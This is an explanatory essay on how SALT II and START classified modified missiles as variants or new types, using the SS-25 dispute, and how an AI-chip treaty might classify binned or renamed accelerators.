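# New type or variant: how arms treaties classified modified weapons, and how an AI chip treaty might classify modified accelerators

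## Why treaties sort equipment into types

In arms control, a type is a class of item that a treaty names and then limits or counts. Under the nuclear treaties between Washington and Moscow, the Soviet SS-18 missile was one type and the American B-52 bomber another. When engineers fit a new guidance system, lengthen a fuel tank or strip the bomb racks out of an aircraft, somebody has to decide whether the altered item still belongs to the old type. The two governments argued over such decisions for decades because the answers affected large numbers of weapons. A treaty limiting the processors used for artificial intelligence (AI) would face the same problem, since their makers often modify and rename them.

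### Counting by type

The most direct way to check a limit on warheads would have been to open every missile, which neither superpower would have accepted during the Cold War. There were also a great many missiles. In September 1990 the United States had 2,246 long-range missiles and bombers and the Soviet Union had 2,500, according to *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Treaty Text*, a US government commentary hosted by the Federation of American Scientists. Each side could watch the other from outside with its own satellites, radars and listening posts, which diplomats call national technical means. A satellite can find a missile silo but can't see how many reentry vehicles, the cones that carry warheads back down through the atmosphere, are under the missile's nose.

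The negotiators of START, the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty of 1991, avoided this problem by counting launchers instead of warheads. As the Congressional Research Service explained in *The New START Treaty* (2022), each government counted the other's launchers, assumed that every working launcher held a missile, and multiplied by a number of warheads that the two had agreed for that type of missile and entered in a shared database. In most cases this was the highest number with which the owner had tested the type. Under this method, called attribution, the same number applied to every missile of the type, however many warheads a particular one carried. The Soviet Union had 308 heavy intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) at ten warheads each, so they counted as 3,080. If one silo held a missile with six warheads, or stood empty, the total stayed at 3,080. The treaty's official glossary,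 the US State Department's *Terms and Their Definitions*, accordingly defines "warhead" as a unit of account rather than a physical object.

The number of warheads attributed to a weapon could differ greatly from the number it carried. The United States rebuilt four Trident submarines to carry conventional cruise missiles but left their missile compartments in place. START continued to count each submarine as carrying 24 ballistic missiles with 8 warheads apiece, so the four counted as 768 warheads although they no longer carried any ballistic missiles. Bombers, in contrast, could be undercounted. An American bomber equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles counted as 10 warheads, although it could carry up to 20, and a bomber without such missiles counted as one, although it could carry 16 or more bombs and short-range missiles. Both sides knew this when they signed, and accepted a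 less accurate count in exchange for one they could check.

When every item of a type has the same value, differences within the type don't affect the total. START called a recognisably different version of an existing type a variant. The owner declared it, and the other side had to be able to tell it from the rest of the type. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Terms and Their Definitions*, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, lists two variants of the B-52s equipped for long-range nuclear cruise missiles, the B-52G and the B-52H. American officials chose not to declare variants among their B-52 test aircraft, because they had no need to and would have had to exhibit the aircraft to prove the difference.

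### Two temptations

A government can gain by putting a weapon in the wrong class, and it can do so in either direction.

A treaty might forbid new types of missile and treat a missile as new if its length differs by more than 10 percent from that of every declared type. If country A has 200 declared missiles, each 20 metres long, and builds a much better one that is 22.4 metres long, the treaty forbids the new missile because it is 12 percent longer. But A could declare a length of 21.5 metres, a change of 7.5 percent, and present the missile as an improved version of the old one. Unless the other side can prove that the missile is 90 centimetres longer than declared, A can replace all 200 missiles with a weapon that the treaty was supposed to keep out. If the other side has no good measurement of the old missile, A could instead admit to 22.4 metres and claim that the old one was 20.4 metres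 long, which brings the difference just under 10 percent. In the 1980s the United States accused the Soviet Union of passing off a new missile, the SS-25, as a modernised old one.

Country B is bound by a different treaty, one that allows new types but caps attributed warheads at 1,000. B is at the limit, with 100 missiles of a type attributed ten warheads each. It takes 50 of them, alters the casing slightly, loads four warheads instead of ten and declares them a new type with an attributed value of four. The treaty now counts 500 warheads on the old missiles and 200 on the altered ones, so B can build 75 more of the altered missiles before it reaches 1,000 again. But the altered missile can still lift ten warheads. If B later refits all 125 to carry ten, it will have 1,250 warheads on those and 500 on the old missiles, or 1,750 in all, without building another missile.

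A stricter margin would stop A but help B. If the margin is cut from 10 percent to 5, A's missile counts as new, and is therefore illegal, even at the false length of 21.5 metres. But B then has to stretch a 20-metre missile by only a little more than one metre to get a fresh count, instead of by more than two. A wider margin makes B's trick harder and A's easier. The right margin therefore depends on how the treaty treats new types, and a treaty that both bans some new types and attaches counts to old ones carries some of each risk.

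START's negotiators dealt with the relabelling problem by specifying the measurable differences a missile needed to count as new. According to the US analysis of the definitions, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, the aim was to make a country do significant work, including engineering development and flight-testing, before it could declare a missile new.

### SALT II, START and New START

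Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, named after the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, in Vienna on 18 June 1979. It capped each side's missile launchers and heavy bombers at 2,400, falling to 2,250 from January 1981. It also banned new types of ICBM, except that each side could test and deploy one new light ICBM, so Country A's temptation was strongest under this treaty. The text, which the National Academies reprint as *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Union of Soviet Socialist Republics*, relies on types throughout. For example, once a side had tested a launcher with a missile carrying several independently aimed warheads, every launcher of that type counted against the lower limit for such launchers, apart from those kept for tests and training. To check compliance, each side relied on its own national technical means, and both promised not to interfere with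 the other's or hide things from them. The US Senate never voted on SALT II and it never entered into force, though both governments said for some years that they would keep to its terms.

START was signed on 31 July 1991 and was in force from December 1994 to December 2009. It limited each side to 1,600 deployed missiles and bombers and 6,000 attributed warheads, with lower limits within that total for heavy and for mobile missiles. START allowed most new types, though not new heavy ICBMs, so the incentive shifted towards tricks like Country B's. It also let each side inspect the other's bases. The Federation of American Scientists' *Glossary of Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty Terms* counts twelve kinds of inspection.

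New START, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in April 2010, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 800 deployed and non-deployed launchers and bombers. For missiles, it replaced attributed warhead counts with declarations of how many warheads each side's missiles actually carried. Up to ten times a year, the other side could pick one missile or three bombers at random and check the declaration. The Congressional Research Service noted that inspectors could also use serial numbers in the database to confirm that a missile was the expected one. Each bomber still counted as one warhead because neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so an inspection would have found none. Russia suspended its part in the treaty in February 2023. In September 2025 it proposed that both sides keep to the central limits for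 a year after the treaty's end date, but the United States did not respond, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. Nothing had replaced it by that August, when the Russian daily Kommersant marked six months since its expiry in *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026).

Each treaty had a commission, not a court, where delegates from the two sides could raise complaints: the Standing Consultative Commission for SALT II, the Joint Compliance and Inspection Commission for START and the Bilateral Consultative Commission for New START. According to the US commentary on START hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, if one side fielded a wholly new kind of weapon that it claimed the treaty did not cover, and the other side objected, the first had to try to settle the matter in the commission but did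 not have to hold the weapon back in the meantime.

### How an accelerator is made and named

No treaty on AI chips exists, so no one has yet had to agree on what counts as a type of chip. There are several possible definitions based on the manufacturing process, and they would group chips differently.

An accelerator is a processor built for the arithmetic used in training and running AI. Its design consists of many nearly identical compute units with shared circuitry around them. A factory prints copies of the design on a disc of silicon, then cuts the disc into pieces called dies. The dies for the most powerful accelerators are large for the industry, at around 8 square centimetres, and a larger die is more likely to contain a flaw.

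As an invented but plausible example, suppose that a disc holds 60 dies of 8 square centimetres each, and that flaws fall at random at an average of 0.1 per square centimetre. Each die then has 0.8 flaws on average, and a share of e^(−0.8), or about 45 percent, have none. That gives about 27 perfect dies. About 22 more have exactly one flaw, and the remaining 11 have two or more. A company that sold only the perfect dies would throw away more than half of what it made.

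A chipmaker tests its dies and sorts them into grades by how many of their parts work and how fast they run, a process called binning. If the design has 100 compute units, the company might sell one product with all 100 switched on and a cheaper one with 90. To make the second, it disables the broken units and then enough working ones to leave every die with exactly 90. Even flagship products have units disabled. Nvidia's A100, a data-centre accelerator from 2020, has 108 of the 128 compute units in its design switched on. Manufacturers can disable units by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon or through firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and the method affects whether a buyer could switch the units back on.

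Besides disabling defective units on a chip, a company may disable working ones because more customers want the cheap grade than the expensive one. It may also limit a chip's performance to stay under a legal threshold, as Nvidia did with the H20, a reduced version of its Hopper chips for the Chinese market.

The die then goes into a package, the housing that connects it to a circuit board. A package can hold one die or several, and in AI accelerators it usually also holds stacks of fast memory. Memory is a separate choice from the die, and it matters because a large AI model has to fit in it and the model's data has to reach the compute units quickly. Nvidia sold the A100 with 40 gigabytes of memory and later with 80, under the same name. Two grades of die, two sizes of memory and a choice of one or two dies per package make eight possible products from one design.

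The product name comes last, and it is the part least tied to the hardware. A company doesn't have to change the name when the chip changes. It may move production to a different factory, which generally means a new layout, or replace one die with two, and keep the name because customers know it. Huawei has sold several different chips under the name Ascend 910, with and without a letter at the end. Companies also sell the same or nearly the same hardware under another name, which the industry calls rebadging.

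If a chip treaty treated each product name as a type, the companies under the limits would decide what counted as new, and they could repeat Country B's trick by renaming a product. If it treated each design as a type, the chip with 90 working units and the chip with 100 would get the same attributed value. A package with two such dies would also get that value, unless the treaty counted dies instead of packages.

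## The SS-25: modernised missile or prohibited new one

In late October 1982 the Soviet Union began flight-testing a ten-warhead missile, which the Americans called the SS-24, at the Plesetsk test centre in northern Russia. Moscow told them that it was the one new type of ICBM that SALT II allowed each side. On 8 February 1983 a smaller, truck-mounted missile with a single warhead, the SS-25, flew from the same place. Moscow explained it only after Washington asked, saying that it was a modernised SS-13, a model from the late 1960s, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Charges of Treaty Violations* (1984). SALT II allowed a modernised SS-13, but if the SS-25 was a new type, it was the Soviet Union's second and broke the limit.

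### The 5 percent rule

Article IV(9) allowed "one new type of light ICBM". The agreed definitions, as reprinted by the National Academies, compare a missile with the ICBMs that the two countries had flight-tested by 1 May 1979. The missile was new if it had a different number of stages, if any stage used solid fuel instead of liquid or the reverse, or if it differed by more than 5 percent in any one of length, largest diameter, launch-weight or throw-weight. Launch-weight is the weight of the fully loaded missile. Throw-weight is the weight it delivers: the reentry vehicles, the devices that aim and release them, and decoys or other aids for getting past defences.

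The list left out accuracy, guidance and explosive power, and moving a missile from a silo to a truck did not make it new. Early in the talks the Carter administration wanted to ban almost all changes to ICBMs, including to their guidance systems, but it gave up, partly because the Pentagon was planning its own upgrades. The delegations settled on the 5 percent margin in 1978. According to the Federation of American Scientists, they had concluded by then that smaller changes would be hard to detect with aerial photography and remote monitoring. One senior American official said the result let the Soviets make "endless, elegant modifications within a strict set of parameters". In the Washington Post's *Two Sticking Points of SALT* (1986), Ralph Earle, the last head of the American delegation, called the restriction on new types only "a gesture" towards the limits on quality that Washington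 had wanted.

The 5 percent limit applied to decreases as well as increases, so a missile could also count as new if it became smaller or lighter. After agreeing to that figure, the Soviet delegation suddenly proposed to limit only increases. American analysts suspected that the Soviets wanted to be free to build a smaller missile, perhaps a single-warhead replacement for one of their older models. The final text kept the limit on decreases, but it allowed a missile's launch-weight or throw-weight to fall by more than 5 percent if this happened only because the missile carried fewer reentry vehicles or decoys, and less propellant to match.

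While a country was still developing its one new type, it could change the missile's dimensions and weights freely. The 5 percent margin applied only from the 25th launch, or from the last launch before deployment if that came earlier. Some analysts thought Moscow could therefore have presented the SS-25 as an early form of the SS-24, provided that the two had the same number of stages and burned the same kind of fuel. The Soviets never tried this. Moscow could have tested both missiles but kept only one, because once the margin applied, every missile of the type had to stay within 5 percent of the same values.

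### The American charge

The SS-13 was an odd missile for the Soviet Union to claim it had modernised. Soviet engineers first tested it in 1965 and had serious trouble with its guidance and solid-fuel motor, and the Soviet Union deployed only 60. But the SS-13 and the SS-25 both had three stages and burned solid fuel, so only a difference in their measurements could make the SS-25 a new type. *The SS–X–24 and SS–X–25* (Timbie, 1985), a State Department memorandum, says the United States disputed the Soviet claim because of the difference in throw-weight.

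The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Missile Violates Ban, U.S. Charges* described the US case loosely in October 1985, reporting that Washington had noted differences in size, range and propellant. Range was not one of the treaty's criteria. The treaty distinguished only solid from liquid propellant, so it did not matter whether the SS-25 burned a better solid fuel than the SS-13.

Ronald Reagan was cautious about the charge at first. In March 1983, after officials from several agencies had reviewed the case, he said that it was difficult to get "hard and fast evidence" of a violation. In January 1984, when the missile had flown only four or five times, his administration told Congress that the SS-25 was probably a prohibited new type. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (1985), a secret White House directive of 6 February, dropped the "probably". It concluded, on "convincing evidence"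 from two years of tests, that the SS-25 was a second new type and that testing it broke a Soviet commitment. A second White House directive with the same title, dated 20 December, based the finding on throw-weight and nearly three years of tests. It also called the Soviet deployment of the missile, which had begun that year, a further violation.

In both directives, Reagan also wrote that even if the United States accepted the SS-25 as a modernised SS-13, the missile would break a separate rule on the weight of its reentry vehicle.

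That SALT II rule required that on an existing type of missile with one reentry vehicle and a device for aiming it, the reentry vehicle weigh at least 50 percent of the throw-weight. The rule was meant to prevent a country from adding warheads quickly after leaving the treaty. On most American and Soviet missiles, the reentry vehicles made up about half the throw-weight. Most of the rest was the bus, the small powered stage that aims and releases them, with its guidance and fuel. A missile whose only reentry vehicle took up much less than half would have room for more. American intelligence reportedly estimated that the SS-25's reentry vehicle made up between 40 and 50 percent of its throw-weight. The rule did not apply to a new type, which is why Reagan made the charge conditional.

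A hypothetical example shows how the two charges worked together. Suppose the SS-13 had a throw-weight of 600 kilograms and the SS-25 had one of 900, with a reentry vehicle weighing 405 kilograms, or 45 percent of its throw-weight. A modernised SS-13 could have a throw-weight of at most 630 kilograms, so the SS-25 would be a new type, and the Soviet Union had already used its allowance on the SS-24. Moscow could answer this charge by showing that the SS-13's throw-weight was really about 857 kilograms or more, which would put the SS-25 within the 5 percent margin. But the SS-25 would then belong to an existing type, and its reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least 450 kilograms, half its throw-weight, which is 45 kilograms more than it weighs.

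Soviet officials replied that the reentry vehicle weighed more than half the throw-weight, and implied that a lighter instrument package had replaced it in test flights. This made the first charge harder to answer. In the example, the rest of the payload weighs 495 kilograms. The real reentry vehicle would have to weigh at least as much, bringing the SS-25's throw-weight to at least 990 kilograms. To keep the increase within 5 percent, the SS-13's throw-weight would have had to be at least 943 kilograms, more than 50 percent above the American estimate. Moscow had a stronger argument in claiming that the SS-25 delivered less than Washington believed, because a lower throw-weight helped answer both charges. If the figure was really 810 kilograms, a reentry vehicle of 405 kilograms made up exactly half, and the SS-13 needed to deliver only 771. Marshal Sergei Akhromeyev, the Soviet chief of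 staff, made that argument in June 1986 and also claimed that Washington had underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight.

Some American officials thought Moscow might use another defence. The SS-13 had no bus, and SALT II had a much more lenient rule for single-warhead missiles without one, which required only that the reentry vehicle weigh at least as much as the lightest one on any of the same country's multiple-warhead ICBMs. The SS-25 would have easily met this requirement. The Federation of American Scientists called the point debatable and noted that the Soviets had not pursued it. The treaty's wording did not support this defence, because each rule depends on how the missile being tested is equipped, and the SS-25 had a bus.

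### The ban on the SS-16

SALT II also banned one Soviet missile by name, the SS-16, a three-stage, solid-fuel ICBM. Its first two stages formed the basis of the SS-20, a shorter-range missile that the treaty did not cover. The Americans feared that in a crisis the Soviets could add the third stage to their SS-20s to turn them into ICBMs. The Soviets agreed not to produce, test or deploy the SS-16, and not to produce its third stage, its reentry vehicle or the device for aiming that vehicle. The third stage had failed repeatedly in tests, so they gave up little that was known to work.

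The SS-16 had flown before May 1979, so a missile that closely matched it would have counted as an existing type under the 5 percent rule, but it would still have been banned. Even a missile that differed from the SS-16 by more than 5 percent would have broken the ban if it used the same third stage. Timbie listed the SS-13, the SS-16 and the SS-20 together as earlier Soviet solid-fuel missiles of about the SS-25's size. In the February 1985 directive, Reagan told a committee of officials to study whether the SS-25 was consistent with the ban. His December findings on the SS-25 did not include a breach of the ban.

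This question was separate from an allegation that the Soviets had deployed SS-16s at Plesetsk. The White House called the alleged deployment a probable violation but conceded that the evidence was "somewhat ambiguous". The Defense Department had told a senator in March 1983 that it did not believe mobile SS-16s were operational there.

The Federation of American Scientists argued from this comparison that, with more foresight, the United States would have listed in SALT II which older Soviet missiles could be modernised and which could not, as it had done with the SS-16. The treaty let the Soviet Union choose any missile in its inventory as the basis for a new one, including one that the Americans had hardly studied.

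### How well Washington knew the SS-13

According to Gertz (1985), in *Soviets Don't Honor SALT, but U.S. Will*, a report in the Washington Times, the Soviet defence was that the United States had underestimated what the older missile, the SS-13, could carry. This was hard to dismiss because the SS-13 had flown in the mid-1960s, when American surveillance was less effective, and the United States never obtained complete data on its launch-weight or throw-weight. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the American intelligence community had acknowledged that its data on the missile were spotty. Miller (1985), in *SALT Shakers*, contrasted the case with other compliance disputes, which arose from vague drafting. Here, he wrote, "The treaty is clear; the evidence is not." Observing more SS-25 tests could improve the estimates for that missile, but not the SS-13 estimates they were compared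 with.

Moscow's case required the Americans to have underestimated the SS-13's throw-weight, and press accounts differ on the gap between the two missiles. In the summer of 1986 the Washington Post, citing the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, reported that the SS-25's throw-weight was 50 percent greater than the SS-13's. Gertz had written a year earlier that the administration believed the SS-13 had only half the SS-25's throw-weight, which would make the SS-25's 100 percent greater. Someone may have turned "50 percent more" into "half". The Post's figure is preferable because it comes from a named agency. If the Americans were right about the SS-25, the SS-13's true throw-weight had to be 43 percent above their estimate for the newer missile to fall within the margin. On Gertz's figure it had to be 90 percent above.

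Gordon Humphrey, a senator who opposed SALT II, raised the problem of measurement before the SS-25 was publicly known. In *Analysis and Compliance Enforcement in SALT Verification*, Humphrey (1980) wrote that American uncertainty about the volume of Soviet ICBMs was reportedly around 10 percent, and asked how anyone could then verify a 5 percent change. The question was a good one, but the comparison was flawed because SALT II did not limit volume. A missile's volume depends on its length and the square of its diameter, so errors of about 3 percent in each dimension produce a 10 percent error in volume. Similarly, a missile could grow by 5 percent in both length and diameter, gain almost 16 percent in volume and still not count as new.

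Throw-weight is harder to estimate than length because it can't be measured from a photograph. Suppose American estimates of it were uncertain by 10 percent for each missile. The SS-13 might then deliver 10 percent more than estimated and the SS-25 10 percent less, so an analyst could be certain of a violation only if the estimated gap exceeded 28 percent. Many real violations of a 5 percent rule would fall below that and go unproven, but a 50 percent gap would be well above it. For the true gap to be only 5 percent, the Americans would have to have underestimated the SS-13 and overestimated the SS-25 by about 18 percent each. That is possible for a missile they had barely observed, but the Soviet case required errors larger than ordinary measurement error.

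### Encrypted test data

The best evidence on throw-weight came from telemetry, the data that a missile transmits by radio during a test flight. It usually filled 40 to 60 channels, with readings such as acceleration, fuel consumption and warhead release. Each country intercepted the other's telemetry, and American analysts could work out launch-weight and throw-weight by combining channels. The Soviets had begun to encrypt some of their telemetry in the 1970s. In two tests of the SS-18 in 1978, they encrypted for the first time data that would have helped to establish the missile's throw-weight.

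SALT II allowed encryption except where it impeded verification, but the negotiators never agreed on which channels verification required. American intelligence agencies had wanted a complete ban, but the Pentagon and the Soviets both had data to protect. According to the Washington Post, officials under both Carter and Reagan conceded that deciding when encryption went too far was a "judgment call".

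The Soviets sharply increased their encryption around 1981, and American officials said it was heaviest on the SS-25. Published estimates of the encrypted share on new Soviet missiles ranged from 30 to 98 percent. The Soviets maintained that the encryption did not impede verification, and reportedly offered to discuss it if the United States named the channels it needed. American officials replied that the Soviets already knew which ones. A list would also have shown the Soviets which channels American listening posts could use. The Federation of American Scientists thought this was a poor reason to refuse, since the Soviets had already blocked the channels and so presumably knew their value.

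Reagan found in both 1985 directives that encryption on the SS-25 was a deliberate attempt to impede verification. In December he added that the Soviets had concealed the link between the missile and its launcher during testing, which SALT II also prohibited. These findings are somewhat at odds with his finding on throw-weight. If the evidence for that one was convincing, encryption had not stopped the United States from verifying the rule. The administration could answer that encryption had made the work slower and less certain, and that analysts had needed radar, satellites, ships and aircraft to make up for it. But the time they took is weak evidence that encryption slowed them. By Humphrey's account, American intelligence had needed about two years to estimate the size and throw-weight of the SS-19 in the early 1970s, before the Soviets encrypted on a large scale.

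Moscow could have ended the argument by handing over its records on the SS-13. It had done something similar in the mid-1970s, when the United States suspected the Soviets of building new missile silos in breach of an earlier agreement and they provided information showing that the structures did not contain missiles. On the SS-25, the Soviet government issued denials instead. In October 1985 the American defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, announced that deployment had begun and called it an "unquestionable violation". In reply, a Foreign Ministry spokesman, Vladimir Lomeiko, avoided saying that there had been no deployment at all. The Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Spokesman Denies Violations of SALT II Pact* reported him as saying that none had taken place "that could be considered a breach of SALT II".

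### A promise about an unratified treaty

Miller attributed the Soviets' silence on SALT II compliance partly to the United States' refusal to ratify the treaty. Reagan, however, wrote in the December directive of "extensive exchanges" in the treaty's commission and elsewhere, in which the Soviets had insisted that they were in complete compliance. Earle suspected that the lack of ratification had also affected encryption, which in his "subjective view" the Soviets had increased once Washington made clear that it would not ratify the treaty.

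Reagan was accusing the Soviet Union of breaking a political commitment, not a legal obligation. The White House held that both countries had a legal duty not to defeat SALT II's purpose while ratification was pending, and that this duty ended in 1981. In 1982 Reagan decided that the United States would not undercut the treaty as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. The SS-25 first flew in February 1983, so its whole test programme fell under this looser arrangement. Even if the Senate had approved the treaty, it would have expired at the end of 1985.

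Critics of the administration doubted that the violation mattered much. The Federation of American Scientists argued in March 1984 that the SS-25 could not count as a violation without conclusive evidence of a difference above 5 percent, and that the Soviets would gain at most a few years' head start on a second missile. Many American defence specialists welcomed mobile missiles with one warhead, because they are hard to destroy in a surprise attack and poorly suited to launching one. The Federation also thought that a reentry vehicle at 40 to 50 percent of throw-weight left too little room for even one more warhead. It judged the evidence before most of the tests on which Reagan relied in 1985, but the point about military value does not depend on those tests. Reagan answered in the December directive that small violations become precedents for larger ones if nobody corrects them.

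When the public version of the December 1985 findings came out, NZPA's *Arms experts fault report* quoted Spurgeon Keeny, the head of the Arms Control Association, calling it an "unbalanced assessment". He said the Soviet Union was for the most part clearly complying with its agreements. Michael Krepon of the Carnegie Endowment objected that the administration had left out Soviet steps to dismantle older launchers and bombers, and an unnamed American official called the report a "political document". These critics objected to the report's balance and to other findings, but none of them claimed that the SS-25's throw-weight was within 5 percent of the SS-13's.

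The United States also had reasons to want the rule gone. It had used its allowance on the MX, a ten-warhead missile, and was developing the Midgetman, a small single-warhead missile that would count as a second new type as soon as it flew. In June 1985 Reagan declared that the Soviet Union could not correct the SS-25 violation and reserved the right to an equivalent American response. On 27 May 1986 he announced that the United States would no longer base its forces on SALT II. Weinberger said a few days later that the Soviets had deployed 72 SS-25s, "each one a violation".

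The treaty's commission held a special session on the decision that July, at Moscow's request. The Americans repeated an offer of mutual restraint, and the Soviets turned it down. On 28 November the United States deployed its 131st bomber equipped for long-range cruise missiles and so stopped observing SALT II in practice. The White House's *National Security Decision Directive 260*, from early 1987, left Soviet conduct under SALT II out of its findings because the treaty was now "behind us". In the same directive, Reagan said he expected the Soviets to test, within three years, a new version of the SS-25 that might carry several warheads, the kind of growth the 50 percent rule had been meant to prevent.

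### What Moscow declared in 1991

The two governments never agreed on how to classify the SS-25 under SALT II. The data they later exchanged under START list 40 deployed SS-13s and 288 deployed SS-25s as separate types with one warhead each, according to the Federation of American Scientists (1991). The separate entries are not an admission that the American charge was right, because START allowed most new types and Moscow no longer had a reason to call the SS-25 a version of the SS-13.

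## START's measurements for new types and variants

START allowed most new types but gave each a fixed warhead count, so the main temptation was to call an old missile new, the reverse of the temptation under SALT II. The negotiators therefore made most of the margins wider than SALT II's 5 percent. They also wrote rules for proving that a supposedly new missile was different.

### The test for a new type

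The U.S. State Department's *Definitions Annex* contains the legal wording. A missile was a new type if it differed from every previously declared type in at least one of the ways listed in the right-hand column. The middle column lists the smaller changes that made it a variant of an existing type.

| Feature | Variant | New type |
|---|---|---|
| Number of stages | – | Any difference |
| Propellant of any stage | – | Solid instead of liquid, or the reverse |
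| Launch weight | – | 10 percent or more |
| Length without front section | More than 3 but less than 10 percent | 10 percent or more |
| Length of first stage | More than 3 but less than 10 percent | 10 percent or more, or 5 percent with a throw-weight increase of at least 21 percent |
| Diameter of first stage | More than 3 but less than 5 percent | 5 percent or more |

The front section is the nose of the missile, including the reentry vehicles and their cover. Missile length was measured without it, so a longer nose cone did not help a missile qualify. The length of the first stage meant the length of the rocket motor for a solid-fuel missile and the combined length of the propellant tanks for a liquid-fuel one, so a government couldn't reach the margin by adding a hollow extension.

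START had a similar safeguard for the number of stages. According to the US government's analysis of the definitions, hosted by the Federation of American Scientists, a section of the missile counted as a stage only if its engine could add more than 1,000 metres per second to the payload's speed. The negotiators chose this threshold to exclude the bus, so fitting one to a three-stage missile did not turn it into a four-stage missile.

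Under the first-stage margins, a country would have to do real engineering work before it could claim a new type. Making a first stage 10 percent longer adds about 10 percent more propellant, and so does making it 5 percent wider, because volume grows with the square of the diameter. On a solid-fuel missile, either change requires a new motor casing and a new block of propellant, and engineers would want to flight-test the result before relying on it. A new guidance system or a better warhead also takes years of work, but START, like SALT II, did not count either toward a new type.

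A new type of missile could differ from each older type in a different way. It could have more stages than one older type, a different propellant from another and a wider first stage than a third. Moving a missile from a submarine to a silo, or the reverse, did not make it a new type. The treaty then treated every missile of that type as both land-based and submarine-based, and kept the type's old warhead count.

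### Why only an increase in throw-weight counted

Under START, either an increase or a decrease in launch weight, length or diameter could help qualify a missile as a new type. For throw-weight, only an increase counted, probably because a country can reduce throw-weight without building anything.

Suppose a missile can deliver 4,000 kilograms and counts as ten warheads. Its owner removes six warheads, flies it with 1,800 kilograms and announces that its throw-weight has fallen by 55 percent. If that made the missile a new type, it would count as fewer warheads, even though the owner could put the six back at any time.

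A missile can carry a heavier payload over a shorter distance, so an owner could also fake an increase in throw-weight by flying a shorter test. *Agreed Statements*, an annex to START, dealt with this by setting a minimum test range. As the US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Annex on Agreed Statements* explains, a new ICBM had to demonstrate its higher throw-weight over at least 11,000 kilometres, or at least 10,000 if it couldn't fly that far.

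The Soviets could not use the shorter distance for a missile they claimed was new in comparison with the SS-25. They had already flown the SS-25 with its heaviest payload more than 10,000 kilometres. Testing a successor over only 10,000 kilometres could have shown a large gain in throw-weight without much redesign, so the negotiators insisted on 11,000 kilometres.

A 21 percent increase in throw-weight over an older missile did not make a missile new unless its first stage was also at least 5 percent longer or shorter than that same missile's. For example, a missile would not have qualified under this rule if it had 25 percent more throw-weight than type A but an identical first stage, and a first stage 6 percent longer than type B's but the same throw-weight.

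The U.S. State Department's *Protocol on ICBM and SLBM Throw-weight* also barred both countries from raising an existing type's throw-weight more than 21 percent above its initial declared figure. A designer who wanted a larger increase had to change the missile enough to make it a new type.

A new missile's declared throw-weight had to be at least the maximum it could deliver to 11,000 kilometres. The owner calculated that maximum with its own methods, but the protocol fixed the assumptions: a round Earth that doesn't rotate, no air resistance on the reentry vehicle, full propellant tanks, and at most 1 percent of the propellant left unused in a solid-fuel missile or 2 percent in a liquid-fuel one. This made it harder to test a powerful missile with a light load and declare the lower figure. A disputed figure stood until the two sides settled the matter in the treaty's commission.

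### Compulsory variants

SALT II had let governments make changes of less than 5 percent without declaring them. Under *Agreed Statements*, a missile had to count as a variant if one of its dimensions differed from that of another missile of its type by more than 3 percent but less than the new-type margin. For differences below 3 percent, the owner could choose whether to declare a variant.

If a missile is 18 metres long without its front section, adding 40 centimetres is a 2.2 percent change, which the owner need not declare. Adding 90 centimetres, or 5 percent, makes the missile a compulsory variant, and adding 1.8 metres, or 10 percent, makes it a new type.

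A variant kept the warhead count of its type. But the other side had to be able to distinguish it, so a government couldn't enlarge a missile by 9 percent without disclosing the change. The two countries still had to agree on how to exhibit some of these missiles. For example, a U.S. Department of Defense list of agreements reached under START includes one on exhibiting the first stage of the silo-based variant of the SS-24.

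### Weighing and measuring missiles

Inspectors can measure a missile's length and diameter with simple tools if they have access to it. START required each country to exhibit its missiles so that the other could check the declared dimensions. According to the *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Memorandum of Understanding*, a US government commentary on the treaty's database, the United States would begin these exhibitions before START entered into force. The two countries were also to update the database every six months.

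Launch weight is harder to check because it includes all the fuel and the payload. When a missile's owner claimed a new type based on launch weight, START gave the other side's inspectors the right to weigh both the old missile and the new one, or to determine their weights by another agreed method. The two governments had to agree on the procedure in the commission before the owner deployed the new missile.

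This right applied only when the owner said a missile was new. It would not have helped the United States in the 1980s, when the Soviet Union said the SS-25 was not a new type. Under START, a country that suspected its rival of hiding a new type had to rely on exhibitions, inspections and flight-test data.

START provided much better flight-test data than before because it banned most encryption of telemetry and required the two countries to exchange tapes of it. Neither rule was in place when American analysts tried to estimate the SS-25's throw-weight.

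START also helped with the other difficulty in that case, the poor American data on the SS-13. When a country retired a missile type, its technical characteristics stayed in the database, partly to provide a baseline for judging later missiles. But the exhibition rules in the U.S. State Department's *Annex 11 to the Inspection Protocol* made an exception for the SS-13, which the Soviets would not exhibit as an assembled missile.

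### How many warheads a new type counted as

The margins made relabelling difficult, but a government might still have found it worthwhile if it could choose a low warhead count for its new type. START limited that choice. According to the main articles in the U.S. State Department's *START Treaty*, a new type was counted as carrying the largest number of reentry vehicles with which its owner had flight-tested it. Simulated releases, in which the bus made the movements for releasing a warhead but didn't release one, also counted.

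The treaty also set a minimum warhead count for most new missiles. This was 40 percent of the missile's throw-weight divided by the weight of the lightest reentry vehicle flown on that type, rounded down. For example, if a missile has a throw-weight of 4,000 kilograms and its reentry vehicles weigh 190 kilograms each, 40 percent of the throw-weight is 1,600 kilograms, enough for 8.4 reentry vehicles. The missile therefore counts as carrying at least eight warheads, even if its owner has tested it with only four.

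The rule also covered new missiles with one reentry vehicle. If such a missile can deliver 1,000 kilograms and its reentry vehicle weighs 300, the result is 1.3 and it counts as one warhead. If the reentry vehicle weighs 150 kilograms, the result is 2.7 and the missile counts as two. SALT II had dealt with the same danger by banning reentry vehicles that were too light for the missile, while START allowed them but counted some of the unused capacity as additional warheads.

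START let a country openly reduce the number of warheads attributed to certain existing types of missile, by up to 1,250 warheads in total. For most missiles the cut could be no more than four warheads each, and a cut of more than two required the country to destroy the platform that held the reentry vehicles and fit a new one. If a country cut a ten-warhead ICBM to six, none of its new types of ICBM could count as more than six, so it couldn't use the reduction to offset a larger load on a new type.

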